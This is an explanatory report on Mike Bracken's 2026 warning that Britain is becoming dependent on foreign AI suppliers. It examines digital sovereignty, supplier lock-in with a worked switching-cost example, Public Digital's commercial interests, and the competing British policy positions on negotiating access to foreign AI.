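# Mike Bracken's warning that Britain is becoming dangerously dependent on foreign AI

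## What Mike Bracken said and what the dispute is about

Mike Bracken is a British technologist who founded the Government Digital Service, the unit that modernises the government's online services, and led the creation of GOV.UK, the government's main website. In September 2026 he warned that Britain risks becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign technology companies as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through businesses and public services. His warning is part of a wider debate about digital sovereignty, broadly the ability of a state or organisation to make and carry out its own decisions about the technology it relies on. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and people in Britain disagree about whether that is a danger and what to do about it.

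### The report in City AM

City AM, a London business newspaper, published the warning on 21 September 2026. Koopman (2026) began the article, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, by writing that Britain "risks becoming" dependent, but according to the headline it already "is". Figures on AI use could confirm or refute the headline today, whereas the opening sentence is about where Britain is heading and could be true even if its dependence were still modest. The opening sentence is the more careful claim, and the fairer one to hold Bracken to.

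"Dangerously dependent" is in quotation marks in both places, but neither quotes a full sentence of Bracken's that contains it. The direct quotations that follow are about institutions in general. "Institutions rarely lose sovereignty in a crisis," Bracken said. "They lose it one reasonable decision at a time." He added that the biggest risk for many organisations was not that somebody would take control from them but that "they gradually give it away". These sentences don't mention Britain, AI or foreign companies. The article makes that connection through Koopman's paraphrase, in which Bracken said that organisations were steadily giving up control of critical systems as they turned to outside technology and AI suppliers, and through new official statistics on AI use in British business.

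Five weeks later, in Koopman (2026), *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, the same reporter used "dangerously dependent" again, without quotation marks, to summarise a different group's appeal to the government. The phrase may therefore partly reflect City AM's house style. Bracken's quoted sentences are a better guide to his views, and they are milder about foreigners and harsher about British managers than the headline suggests.

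### Bracken, the Government Digital Service and Public Digital

The Government Digital Service (GDS) dates from 2011, when David Cameron's government set out to make online services the normal way of dealing with the state. Government Digital Service's *Mike Bracken appointed as HMG Executive Director for Digital* (2011) announced that Bracken would start on 5 July, in charge of more than 100 staff. He came from Guardian News & Media, and his new post covered digital reform across departments and running Directgov, the government's website for citizens. In October 2012 GOV.UK replaced Directgov and Business Link, the equivalent site for companies. GDS later built shared tools that departments could use instead of buying their own, including GOV.UK Pay for payments and GOV.UK Notify for messages.

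GDS was concerned about suppliers from the start. Francis Maude, the minister responsible for it, blamed reliance on a single supplier for some of the best-known failures in public computing, and GDS tried to steer work towards smaller firms. Bracken took the same line in a *Financial Times* article, listed on his website, against the "Big IT" model of the 1990s. His 2026 warning applies this old concern to AI, though the companies he had in mind in 2011 were not all foreign.

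He left GDS in 2015, worked for the Co-operative Group, and became a founding partner of Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments and large organisations. He also sat on the board of HMRC, the tax authority, from October 2024 until he resigned in April 2025, according to his official biography, *Mike Bracken CBE*. He has no formal say over AI policy, and the unit he founded has little. A reorganisation announced in July and described in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption.

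Public Digital has a commercial interest in the subject. It recommends that organisations carry out a "digital sovereignty assessment", and in autumn 2026 it was bringing out a book, *Digital Sovereignty: The Power to Decide*, by some of the people who built GDS and now advise chief executives and political leaders. By 19 October one of them, Andrew Greenway, was discussing it as a new book in High Variance's podcast episode *The Case Against Government Reform*. Bracken's remarks to City AM closely follow the book's argument that institutions lose control through inertia. The firm is also partly foreign-owned. Public Digital (2020) announced that kyu, an international group of consultancies, had taken a minority stake. *Digital consultancy Public Digital joins Hakuhodo's kyu Collective* (2020) put the stake at 25 per cent and traced it to the Japanese company Hakuhodo. These interests don't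 make the warning wrong, and Bracken has bought and built technology inside government, but he also earns a living from organisations that take such warnings seriously.

### The layers of an AI service

An AI service depends on several layers, which companies in different countries may control. Suppose a resident asks the chatbot on an English council's website when the council will next collect garden waste.

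The question goes first to the application, the software that shows the chat window and decides what to do with the text. The council may have built the application itself or bought it from a British start-up or a large American software company. Whoever controls the application decides which AI model it uses and how hard it would be to switch to another.

Next the application searches the council's data. For this question it needs the collection calendar and perhaps the resident's address. It copies the relevant passages into a message, along with the question and standing instructions about tone and what to refuse. The council is legally responsible for the personal data it uses, but a supplier often stores that data. If the supplier is American, the 2018 CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from it even when the servers are outside the United States. The House of Lords Library describes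 this power in a briefing for a July 2026 debate on technology and national sovereignty.

The application then sends the whole message to a foundation model, which writes the reply. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data, and many products are built on them. If the council uses a leading commercial model, a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic keeps the model on machines it owns or rents, charges for each use, and decides when to retire an old version. The council could instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer may stop improving such a model, but it cannot take back a copy the council already has.

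Either kind of model has to run somewhere, usually in a data centre whose capacity customers rent as a cloud service. Three American companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, had almost two thirds of the world cloud market in 2025, according to figures cited by the House of Lords Library. The data centre may well be in Britain, but that only partly reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. Suppliers now sell "sovereign" services that keep a customer's data within its own country. In *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, Chang (2026) reports that Stanford University researchers examined such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that they give countries more control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology.

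Chips are the bottom layer. Each fragment of the reply takes billions of multiplications, which specialised chips do in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The council never buys them and may not know which kind its chatbot runs on. Chips and data-centre capacity together are called compute.

The reply then passes back through the same layers to the resident's screen. A minister could truthfully call this chatbot British and a critic could call it American, also truthfully, even though a British council runs it using British data and a British firm's application.

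The layers also differ in how quickly a problem would reach the resident. If chip exports were banned, installed chips would keep working for years, and the council would notice only when someone needed to replace or add to them. If the company behind a commercial model withdrew it, the chatbot could stop the same day. A count of foreign suppliers does not show this difference, so it is a poor measure of risk by itself.

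### What digital sovereignty means

Authors agree on little about what digital sovereignty requires. The House of Lords Library finds one consistent theme, a state's capacity to govern the rules, standards, infrastructure and data flows beneath the digital economy in its territory on its own terms. *Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, defines digital sovereignty more broadly as a country's ability to control and shape the technology it relies on.

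Bracken's firm, Public Digital, defines digital sovereignty for organisations rather than countries. An organisation is digitally sovereign when it has the "agency and capacity" to decide its own digital future through well-informed, "intelligent" choices (Public Digital, 2025). The firm credited Bracken with explaining the two parts. Agency is the power to set a direction rather than drift into one. Capacity is the competence to choose well, which requires leaders who understand how digital systems work and procurement staff who can write suitable contracts. The book's definition is almost the same, but Public Digital's *A sample from Digital Sovereignty* calls the choices "deliberate" instead of "intelligent".

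This definition deliberately leaves out ownership. Public Digital's *Our view on digital sovereignty* (2025) rejects complete self-sufficiency as incredibly expensive and likely to cut an organisation off from innovation elsewhere. It proposes aiming for "intelligent dependence", which means deciding what to depend on, under what conditions and for how long.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. If the council compared several models, picked an American one, and tested a fallback it could switch to within a week, it would do well by Public Digital's definition. But on a strict reading of IPPR's, Britain would still not control the technology. The conclusions would be reversed for a council running a home-grown system that none of its staff understood any longer.

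The economist Tera Allas thinks arguments over the exact meaning of control are unproductive. In *AI and sovereignty*, Allas (2026) argues that control comes in degrees and that it is more useful to ask in which layers and for which uses sovereignty is worth paying for. That seems right for policy, since a chatbot about garden waste hardly needs the same protection as a system that supports the armed forces, although someone still has to work out the cost.

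### Three meanings of dependence

"Dependence" is no clearer a word, and people in this argument use it for at least three different things.

The simplest form of dependence is buying from abroad. Britain does this on a large scale with AI, as it does with many other goods, and this is not in itself a weakness. Allas cites a finding by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, that other supplier countries exist for three quarters of concentrated trade, meaning trade dominated by a few suppliers. It is hard to say whether frontier models, the most capable foundation models at a given time, belong in that three quarters, because so few companies anywhere can make them.

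A customer can also depend on a supplier because leaving has become too costly or too risky, which is known as lock-in. The switching cost, or one-off cost of moving, includes new software, data transfer, retraining and the risk that something fails during the move. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, whose findings the House of Lords Library summarises, sees this danger in the public sector's reliance on a few large companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It lists long contracts and supplier-specific data formats among the obstacles to leaving, and it found the government "worryingly comfortable" with the arrangement. Lock-in does not depend on nationality, since a British supplier with an awkward data format can trap a council as firmly as an American one.

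The remaining sense is exposure to another government's decisions. In the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US order barred foreign nationals from using them. The models later returned, but the episode put this meaning at the centre of the British debate. A company can be exposed without being locked in to one supplier. Even if it could switch from Anthropic to OpenAI in an afternoon, that would not help if Washington restricted both. A council that deals only with a British firm is also exposed if the firm's product runs on an American model.

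Bracken's quoted sentences are about how organisations become unable to leave a supplier. The headline suggests a concern with foreign purchases, and much of the alarm that autumn was about foreign governments. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, who leads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, argued in October that the country needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that somebody could cut off. Williamson fears that somebody will take control away, a risk Bracken ranks below gradually surrendering it. Both men can be right, but better contracts and more skilled buyers would help a good deal with Bracken's problem and little with Williamson's.

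### The rival answers

The government has no explicit strategy of digital sovereignty. According to the House of Lords Library, the government has tried to develop some sovereign capabilities in areas such as AI while working with other countries. Critics want a clearer choice, but they favour three different approaches.

One camp wants Britain to keep using the best foreign AI and negotiate secure access to it. Another wants Britain to build more sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that the country owns, controls or can be sure of keeping. Williamson is in this camp, and the trade body UKAI has asked for a single plan for AI sovereignty in the autumn Budget because it finds the present approach too fragmented, according to Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*. A third group would rely on open software and on allies. Amanda Brock,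 who heads the open-technology industry body OpenUK, says in the House of Lords Library's briefing that governments should open technology up instead of policing where it comes from. Reliance on allies is disputed, and Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded from the US restrictions that Britain cannot rely on them and must build out its own technology.

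Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a country should pay for independence it may never need. Much of it comes down to three questions of fact:

- How dependent is Britain now, in each layer and in each sense of the word?
- Could a foreign government or company really cut off access, and would it?
- Would the substitutes, whether British, allied or open-weight, be good enough at a cost the country could bear?

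## The view that control is given away one decision at a time

Bracken makes his case in *Digital Sovereignty: The Power to Decide*, a 240-page book he wrote with Andrew Greenway, James Stewart, Lauren Kahn and Raine Lester, all of whom work for Public Digital. The authors argue that institutions lose control of their technology mainly through inertia, by renewing contracts and putting off decisions until they have few choices left. They think AI speeds this up.

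### Agency, capacity and inertia

The book's definition has two parts, agency (the power to set a direction) and capacity (the competence to choose well), and an organisation can have one without the other. A minister who is free to replace any supplier but has no staff able to judge the alternatives lacks capacity. A skilled technical team lacks agency if its managers never consult it before signing a contract.

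France seems to have lacked capacity when it tried to create a national cloud service in the early 2010s. Bracken (2026), in *Thoughts on 'The Geopolitics of Digital Sovereignty'*, highlighted researcher Clotilde Bomont's conclusion that the plan failed because political decision-makers did not understand cloud technology, but he also pointed to a shortage of money. A later European cloud project will combine up to €1.2bn of public funding and €1.5bn of private investment, while Amazon is spending more than €50bn in France and Spain in 2026 alone. Better-informed ministers would not close a gap of that size, so a lack of competence can only partly explain Europe's weakness in cloud services.

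Public Digital also distinguishes an informed choice from an intelligent one. An informed choice takes account of costs, technical requirements and contract terms, while an intelligent one also considers how the decision will affect the organisation's ability to change course later. A manager who considers only the first three when renewing a contract can therefore still choose badly.

The sample chapter from Public Digital has three stories about leaders in difficulty. In one, a health ministry has the data to track an outbreak, but the data is in separate systems because officials kept postponing a project to connect them. In another, an education charity receives a free attendance platform from a technology company that wants to pool the charity's data with that of its other partners. The third is about an airline and its software supplier. The stories are best read as illustrations, because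 the sample names none of these organisations and readers cannot check the details or tell whether each story comes from a single client.

The three cases also differ more than the authors allow when they blame inertia, "heightened by fear", for all of them. That explanation fits the airline and the ministry, although the ministry's trouble came from failing to build something, and no supplier had trapped it. The charity had a real dilemma, because refusing the platform would keep it independent but might mean doing less for the girls who were dropping out of school.

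### How a sensible purchase leads to lock-in

Lock-in usually starts with a good decision. A supplier with hundreds of customers can often run a system more cheaply and securely than any of them could alone. Public Digital's *Building your company's digital sovereignty* (2025) accepts this. It cites Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who in 2013 warned companies against "undifferentiated heavy lifting", meaning work that every company has to do but that gives none of them an advantage. Public Digital says it still meets too many organisations that waste effort on such work.

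The customer then loses skill, because once a supplier runs the system, there is little reason to keep engineers who could run it. In the Public Digital sample, one vendor had controlled the airline's booking, ticketing and crew scheduling systems for 22 years through annual renewals. The engineers who understood the old system had left long before, and those who remained could configure the vendor's software but could not replace it.

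Meanwhile the organisation adapts to the product. It stores records in the supplier's formats, connects other systems to them, and rewrites its procedures to match what the software allows. Much of this makes the product more useful, but it also means the organisation would have more to convert and rebuild if it left. The cost of switching therefore rises each year without anyone deciding to raise it.

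These decisions weaken the customer's position when the contract comes up for renewal. The airline's chief technology officer had 90 days to respond to 756 pages of revised terms. The vendor wanted the right to pool data on passengers' behaviour from fourteen airlines, including three of this airline's direct competitors. The authors estimated that assembling a new team alone would take twice as long as the 90 days allowed. The last airline that tried to leave the same vendor had spent four years and hundreds of millions on the attempt when its systems failed, stranding 140,000 passengers. The vendor therefore had little reason to believe a threat to leave.

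For years the Canadian government required sensitive data to stay in data centres on Canadian soil, which was a reasonable precaution. But Code for Canada's *The Digital Sovereignty Playbook* explains that the country had no competitive cloud industry of its own, so the rule steered public money towards large American companies with data centres in Canada. The government got cheap and secure services but became more dependent on foreign suppliers. Officials made the rule deliberately, so the mistake was more a failure to foresee its effects than a result of inertia.

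Foreign governments add a separate risk. Public Digital warns that their sanctions, tariffs or export controls may make a service more expensive or harder to get. Lock-in makes this worse, because an organisation that needs four years to leave its supplier cannot switch in time if an order takes effect within days.

### The economics of switching costs

Economists usually predict that when customers find it costly to change supplier, suppliers will compete fiercely for new customers and charge existing ones more. A supplier that expects to keep a customer for years can afford to win it with a low price, or with a free product like the charity's platform, and recover the money later. Buyers who foresee this will insist on a large enough discount at the start that they may lose little over the life of the contract. Buyers who do not foresee it lose more, as do those who start with only one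 serious supplier to choose from.

If the supplier's product is no better than a rival's, the supplier can later charge more than the rival only until leaving becomes cheaper for the customer than staying. How much more it can charge depends on the switching cost and how many years the customer can spread it over.

In an invented example, a government department needs a system for ten years. It pays £10m a year for its current one, and a rival offers an equally good one for £8m a year. Switching costs £3m in year 1 and £1m more for each year the department waits.

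| Year of move | Switching cost (£m) | Savings over the years left (£m) | Net gain from moving (£m) | Highest yearly price at which staying costs no more than leaving (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 17 | 8.30 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 11 | 8.63 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 9.17 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9.60 |
| 7 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 10.25 |
| 9 | 11 | 4 | −7 | 13.50 |

Suppose the department tests each decision against that year's budget. In year 1, moving would save £2m and cost £3m, so it renews. In year 2, moving would still save £2m but would cost £4m, so it renews again, and it will do the same every year. Over the full ten years, however, moving in year 1 would have saved £20m at a cost of £3m, a gain of £17m. Each year of delay reduces that gain by £3m, because the department misses £2m in savings and moving costs £1m more. From year 7 there is no gain left, so if the department looks further ahead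 only then, it will correctly conclude that it should stay.

This is very close to what Bracken described to Koopman as losing sovereignty "one reasonable decision at a time". From year 7 every renewal is reasonable, because correcting the mistake the department made in the first six years would no longer save money.

The department's bargaining position also gets worse. In year 1, a department looking ten years ahead would leave if its supplier charged more than £8.3m a year, so a believable threat to leave could save it up to £1.7m a year without moving. By year 9, the supplier could charge £13.5m a year before leaving became cheaper.

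Year 7 is the turning point partly because the example stops at year 10. A department that always looked ten years ahead, and expected to keep needing such a system, would still gain by moving as late as year 17. The turning point also depends on the rising switching cost. If the department had held that cost at £3m, it would gain £5m by moving in year 7.

### When renewal is the right decision

The department in the example gets trapped only if it looks too few years ahead or ignores the rising cost of leaving. If it looked ten years ahead in year 1, it would leave immediately. The argument therefore depends on whether real institutions are that short-sighted.

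There are good reasons to think that many are. Governments budget by the year. A manager who changes supplier bears the cost of switching and the risk of a public failure, while the savings may go to a successor. A botched move that strands passengers is also more likely to make the news than an overpayment of £2m a year.

Ignorance is probably a smaller part of the problem. Kelly (2026), in *Is full digital sovereignty achievable?*, reported research in which 59 per cent of businesses thought full digital sovereignty unrealistic, and some IT leaders had doubts about it because they knew switching providers was difficult. Public Digital likewise describes leaders who can name their dependencies and explain the risks but still change nothing. If that is typical, a better list of dependencies will not help much unless managers' incentives to act on it also change.

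Fear of switching can also be justified. Suppose moving in year 1 carried a one-in-four chance of a failure costing £80m. The expected loss would be £20m, more than the £17m gain, so the department would be right to stay. The authors treat such caution as inertia that "shows up as prudence", but their own story of 140,000 stranded passengers is a good reason to be cautious.

The 22 renewals also do not prove that the airline made a mistake, because it would have renewed just as often if the vendor had offered the best product throughout. The sample does not compare the vendor's prices or quality with those of its rivals, so nobody can tell whether a customer was trapped or satisfied. If the rival in the example also charged £10m, or charged £8m for a much worse system, the department should renew every year. It might still pay something to keep the option of switching, as insurance against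 the supplier later raising its price or losing its lead, but it would have no overpayment to correct.

Customers can also leave after many years. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, describes how the German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 accounts and over 100 million emails and calendar entries from Microsoft's software to open-source replacements. The migration was a one-off cost, and the state saves over €15m a year in licence fees. Email is easier to move than an airline's booking system, but many organisations would have thought even moving email was too difficult.

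### What AI adds to ordinary lock-in

According to the Public Digital sample, widespread adoption of AI is "compounding this dynamic" because organisations rush to adopt new tools without understanding what they already depend on. This is plausible, since buyers in a hurry pay less attention to the terms for leaving. But a technology can spread quickly without being hard to leave, and AI seems to make leaving harder in some ways and easier in others.

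Swapping one AI model for another can be simpler than replacing older software. A language model takes in text and returns text, and many suppliers accept requests in similar formats, so a program can send the same question to several models and compare the answers. A developer could probably change the model behind a council's garden-waste chatbot in an afternoon, although testing it would take longer.

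The more an organisation asks of a model, the harder that model is to replace. Staff adjust their prompts, or written instructions, by trial and error until the model behaves as they want, and another model may respond differently to the same words. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using other software, may rely on the way one model calls that software and on how much text that model can handle at once. Staff also learn which of the model's mistakes to look for. Suppose the council used an agent to process housing-benefit claims. A new model might get as many claims right as the old one but get different ones wrong, so the council would have to test the whole process again before trusting it.

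Customers have to do some of this work even if they stay with their supplier, because suppliers retire old models and each replacement needs testing. An organisation that keeps a good set of tests can also use them on a rival's model, so changing supplier takes little extra work. An organisation that never wrote any tests may find both kinds of change frightening. The authors' emphasis on capacity seems right, because two customers of the same AI company could differ greatly in how hard it is for them to switch.

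AI may damage in-house skill more than ordinary software does, because it can take over part of the judgement that an organisation employs people for. A booking system, for example, just stores and retrieves records. Public Digital's *PD Newsletter #106* links to an article by Benn Gooch, a doctor who stopped using AI to write up his consultations. He concluded that doctors who used it this way were "externalising a cognitive function that was doing clinical work" without realising it. Staff who no longer practise a task will find it harder to check the supplier's AI or to do the work by hand during a changeover.

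AI can also make it cheaper to leave older software. The same newsletter reports that public servants in the Canadian province of Alberta are using AI to save 95 per cent of the cost of rebuilding critical old government systems. If the department in the invented example could cut its switching cost by as much, moving in year 7 would cost £450,000 instead of £9m and would pay for itself within months, even under the one-year test. Most organisations should expect smaller savings, because rebuilding software is only one part of switching cost, and retraining staff and avoiding failures may not become cheaper at the same rate. The Alberta figure also comes from an article by the province's own minister. Still, the example is a serious problem for the claim that AI simply speeds up lock-in, since AI could also free organisations from some of their oldest suppliers.

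### What the authors propose

Public Digital's *The digital sovereignty dialogue* (2025) recommends that organisations map their dependencies as a practical first step. The firm offers an assessment of infrastructure, software, staff knowledge and the state of each supplier market. It then advises companies to find where change would harm them most and decide whether they can accept that. If they can't, they might add a second vendor or run an open-source product beside a commercial one. They can also plan to do a task by hand in a short crisis.

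The firm borrows a test from Hermann Hauser, a founder of the British chip designer Arm, who meant it for countries. A country should be able to answer yes to at least one of three questions:

- Does it have the critical technology itself?
- Can it get the technology from several other countries?
- If it must rely on a monopoly, does it have guaranteed and unlimited access?

Public Digital admits that almost any organisation would find parts of this very hard. A British company that used only the leading American models would probably have to answer no three times.

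Public Digital's *Products, platforms, protocols* (2026), which is addressed to governments, goes further. It recommends that they build and run their busiest digital services in-house and keep a central record of which outside suppliers provide what, and on what terms. It also recommends that they share platforms, such as Brazil's payment system Pix, and adopt common standards that no single company can overrule, such as openEHR for health records. Finally, it recommends an "escalation ladder", a credible response ready for each stage of a dispute, so that an opponent is less likely to start one. The same logic applies to the department in the invented example, which may never need to leave if it can do so cheaply.

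Some of this advice conflicts. Bracken's *Financial Times* article, republished by Public Digital as *The UK needs to understand digital sovereignty* (2025), said that Britain should support its own AI firms with capital and with public-sector markets reserved for them. Five months later, Public Digital's *Building digital sovereignty* (2026) warned that choosing a home-grown provider does not end lock-in and "simply shifts dependency to a different player". A reserved market would leave public bodies with fewer suppliers and a weaker bargaining position when they renewed contracts, unless several British firms competed for the work. The later article also opposed domestic oligopolies and cited the argument of David Eaves, a specialist in digital government at University College London, that common standards and the ability to move between suppliers matter more than owning every layer of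 the technology.

Public Digital is also ambivalent about bringing work in-house. It advises governments to do so for their busiest services, but warns of a "dangerous instinct" to bring systems in-house and treat ownership as a cure-all. The two positions are compatible if governments keep the few services that matter most in-house and buy the rest, but someone has to decide which services to keep. CV Madhukar, who heads the digital-infrastructure fund Co-Develop, asked which choices a country should make when its capacity is limited, and Public Digital published his question without answering it.

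The capacity to switch suppliers costs money every year. Second vendors, spare engineers and regular tests all look wasteful in a one-year budget, so the short-sightedness that keeps an institution from switching may also keep it from paying for them. The problem is worse if Greenway is right. He argued on High Variance that many government institutions cannot be reformed and can only be replaced, in which case a book of advice for their current leaders will have a limited effect.

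### The firm's commercial interest

Public Digital sells sovereignty assessments, but according to its *AI consulting* it also helps clients to buy and adopt AI and to build the in-house skill to improve it. The firm's turnover grew by 25 per cent in 2025 and its permanent staff rose from 83 to 111, according to its *Media*. Eight days after Koopman's article appeared, a press release, *Leading Technology Consultancy Public Digital Warns Institutions Are Losing Control* (2026), promoted the book with much the same warning. A client that hires consultants because it lacks capacity gains another supplier, even if the consultants intend to pass on their skills.

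This is a reason to be careful with the firm's dramatic unnamed cases and its claim that institutions must act now, but it does not affect the arithmetic of switching costs, which anyone can check. Bodies outside the consultancy business have come to similar conclusions. In *From digital dependence to digital autonomy*, the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, sees a risk of losing control over core processes in education, healthcare and public services, and calls for different procurement choices. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, describes public services that adopt AI to become more efficient, choose established technology companies by default and so entrench their dependence. In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* listed lock-in among the main barriers to digital government.

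Such agreement makes it more likely that lock-in is common. It supports the authors' explanation less strongly, since customers may stay with a supplier out of inertia or because its product is the best. To tell these apart, researchers would need to examine many real renewals and work out how often switching would have been worthwhile.

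## The view that Britain should use the best foreign AI and bargain over access

Bracken wants institutions to remain able to leave a supplier. But almost every supplier of the most capable AI models is American or Chinese, so some people conclude that Britain should accept dependence and negotiate good terms. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the former prime minister's policy organisation, argues for this at length, and the government holds a version of this view.

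### The Tony Blair Institute's case

TBI's argument starts with cost. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. They say the chips alone for Colossus 2, a supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, were likely to cost more than the $6bn xAI raised in a 2024 funding round. A later TBI report, which the House of Lords Library summarises, says that Britain and other middle powers, which have real technical and economic weight but cannot match the two leaders, cannot expect to compete on frontier models.

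TBI also argues that most of the value of AI comes from using it. A hospital benefits when software helps it treat patients sooner, no matter who trained the underlying model. In his foreword, Blair calls failure to get and apply the best systems "one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today", because countries without them will come to depend on countries that have them.

On this view, a government negotiates its sovereignty layer by layer. It might control a few systems that are too critical to outsource, steer others through regulation and purchasing, and depend on foreign companies for the rest. Song and colleagues distinguish good dependence, in which a "maker" develops systems jointly with the supplier or obtains some of the supplier's technology, from bad dependence, in which a "taker" adopts a finished system that it can't modify or audit.

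Their main practical proposal is that governments sign multi-year agreements with the leading AI companies. These would guarantee computing capacity for priority sectors, stable prices, emergency access and the right to audit, and would include "non-interruption clauses". They also propose that each country have enough computing capacity at home to keep AI running for health care and national security if foreign supply fails. The American think tank Brookings (2026) recommends a similar mix of alliances and varied suppliers, which it calls "managed interdependence".

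The June 2026 suspension, five months after TBI's paper, revealed a weakness in the non-interruption clause. A contract binds the supplier but not the supplier's government, so a British customer with such a clause could have hoped for compensation at best. Only an agreement with the US government could deal with that risk.

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to such an agreement. According to Song and colleagues, it obtained secure access to advanced American compute by accepting US export controls and limits on its work with China. TBI presents this as a success, and it may be one for the Emirates, but the terms reduced the country's freedom to choose its partners, which is also part of sovereignty.

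### How a chokepoint gives a country leverage

A country can bargain for better terms if others need something from it. A chokepoint is a technology or a stage in a supply chain that someone can disrupt or exploit because users have few other sources. Controlling one gives a country leverage when buyers can't replace the supply in time and would lose more from a stoppage than the seller would. The seller may never need to stop deliveries, because buyers who know this will avoid a quarrel.

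The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML, which has an effective monopoly on the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits on chips. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) report in *Technological Chokepoints* that it sells only about 40 of its most advanced systems a year, at prices from roughly $220m each. Its rivals Nikon and Canon have dropped out, and a replacement would take years to develop. Without these machines, nobody can mass-produce the most advanced chips that AI companies use. If another country threatened the Netherlands' AI supply, the Dutch could therefore, in theory, respond by threatening to disrupt everyone's supply of chips.

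Sim and colleagues doubt that it could do so in practice. The Dutch government has coordinated its decisions on exporting the machines closely with Washington, and American policy has at times shaped them. ASML has so few large customers that cutting off a major market would probably ruin it. Threats also encourage buyers to develop their own machines, as China is trying to do. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence, so Washington could retaliate in other areas. ASML is also a private company and may not want to be an instrument of foreign policy. Sim and colleagues conclude that a country should hold such a chokepoint jointly with allies, as a deterrent, and rarely use it.

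To decide where to act, they assess each technology for exposure (how much the country depends on it and how hard it would be to replace), strategic importance, and feasibility (whether the government can do anything about the dependence). They rate Britain's reliance on American cloud companies high on exposure and importance but low on feasibility, and cite the collapse of UKCloud, a British-owned provider. They therefore advise Britain to reduce lock-in and protect the most sensitive uses rather than try to build a rival. They are more hopeful about AI models, at least in their study of Singapore, because customers can switch between models through shared interfaces and adapt open ones.

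### The government's doctrine

In February 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee on human rights that sovereign AI meant a state's ability to have "strategic leverage" over the technology. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said this would let the state be sure of "ongoing access to critical inputs" and of meeting its economic and security goals. Under this definition, a country without its own frontier model would qualify if it had reliable access to one.

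Narayan described three steps towards this leverage. Britain must get enough of the critical inputs, above all chips, wherever they come from. It should then buy from several suppliers so that it can bargain. Finally, it should "build British" in the parts of the technology where it is strong. The government has committed £1.6bn to this last aim.

Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) reproduces part of a March debate in which Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether a large language model was one of these inputs and whether it had to be British. Narayan said there was no "binary answer". He said it was still uncertain how much capability would end up in closed models and how much in open-weight ones, and that Britain might need to develop some smaller models itself.

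Onwurah also illustrated the theory of leverage, saying that if Britain led the world in protein folding, Google might be less inclined to switch off ChatGPT when Britain sided with Denmark over Greenland. But ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI. As in her example, the company that values a British strength may not be the one that controls what Britain needs, and neither company decides American foreign policy.

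Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, put the same idea more confidently in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), saying that Britain should be a "keystone" in the world's technology, a partner that others could not do without. Yet in UK Sovereign AI's post *24 months*, the technology secretary admitted that protecting children on social media was harder because Britain was negotiating with firms whose headquarters and lawmakers were "an ocean away". Britain would face the same difficulty in negotiations over AI.

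In a written answer on 10 July, soon after the June suspension, Narayan said the government saw reliance on overseas AI providers "less as an issue of dependence on any single country" than as overreliance on narrow supply chains or single points of failure, according to the House of Lords Library. In April he had described the government's policy on Chinese technology as "actor-agnostic", according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2026), so the July wording was not simply an attempt to avoid offending Washington.

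The answer is persuasive for chips. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, advanced compute depends on a few manufacturing and packaging hubs, and an earthquake at one of them would hurt Britain whatever its relations with the country concerned. The answer is less persuasive for frontier models. The United States also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the House of Lords Library, so a customer of both OpenAI and Anthropic would still have depended on the US government for access.

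### The July reorganisation

Later in July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that Narayan kept the AI brief and became the first AI minister to attend cabinet. He now works in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

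There is little sign that the doctrine changed. In a *Sunday Times* interview that summer, summarised in Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*, the minister said the aim was to use global technology "on your terms", not to become completely independent. But his emphasis shifted towards safety. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority" and said AI would be a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A week later, the government's science advisers were still asking for a sovereignty plan, according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026).

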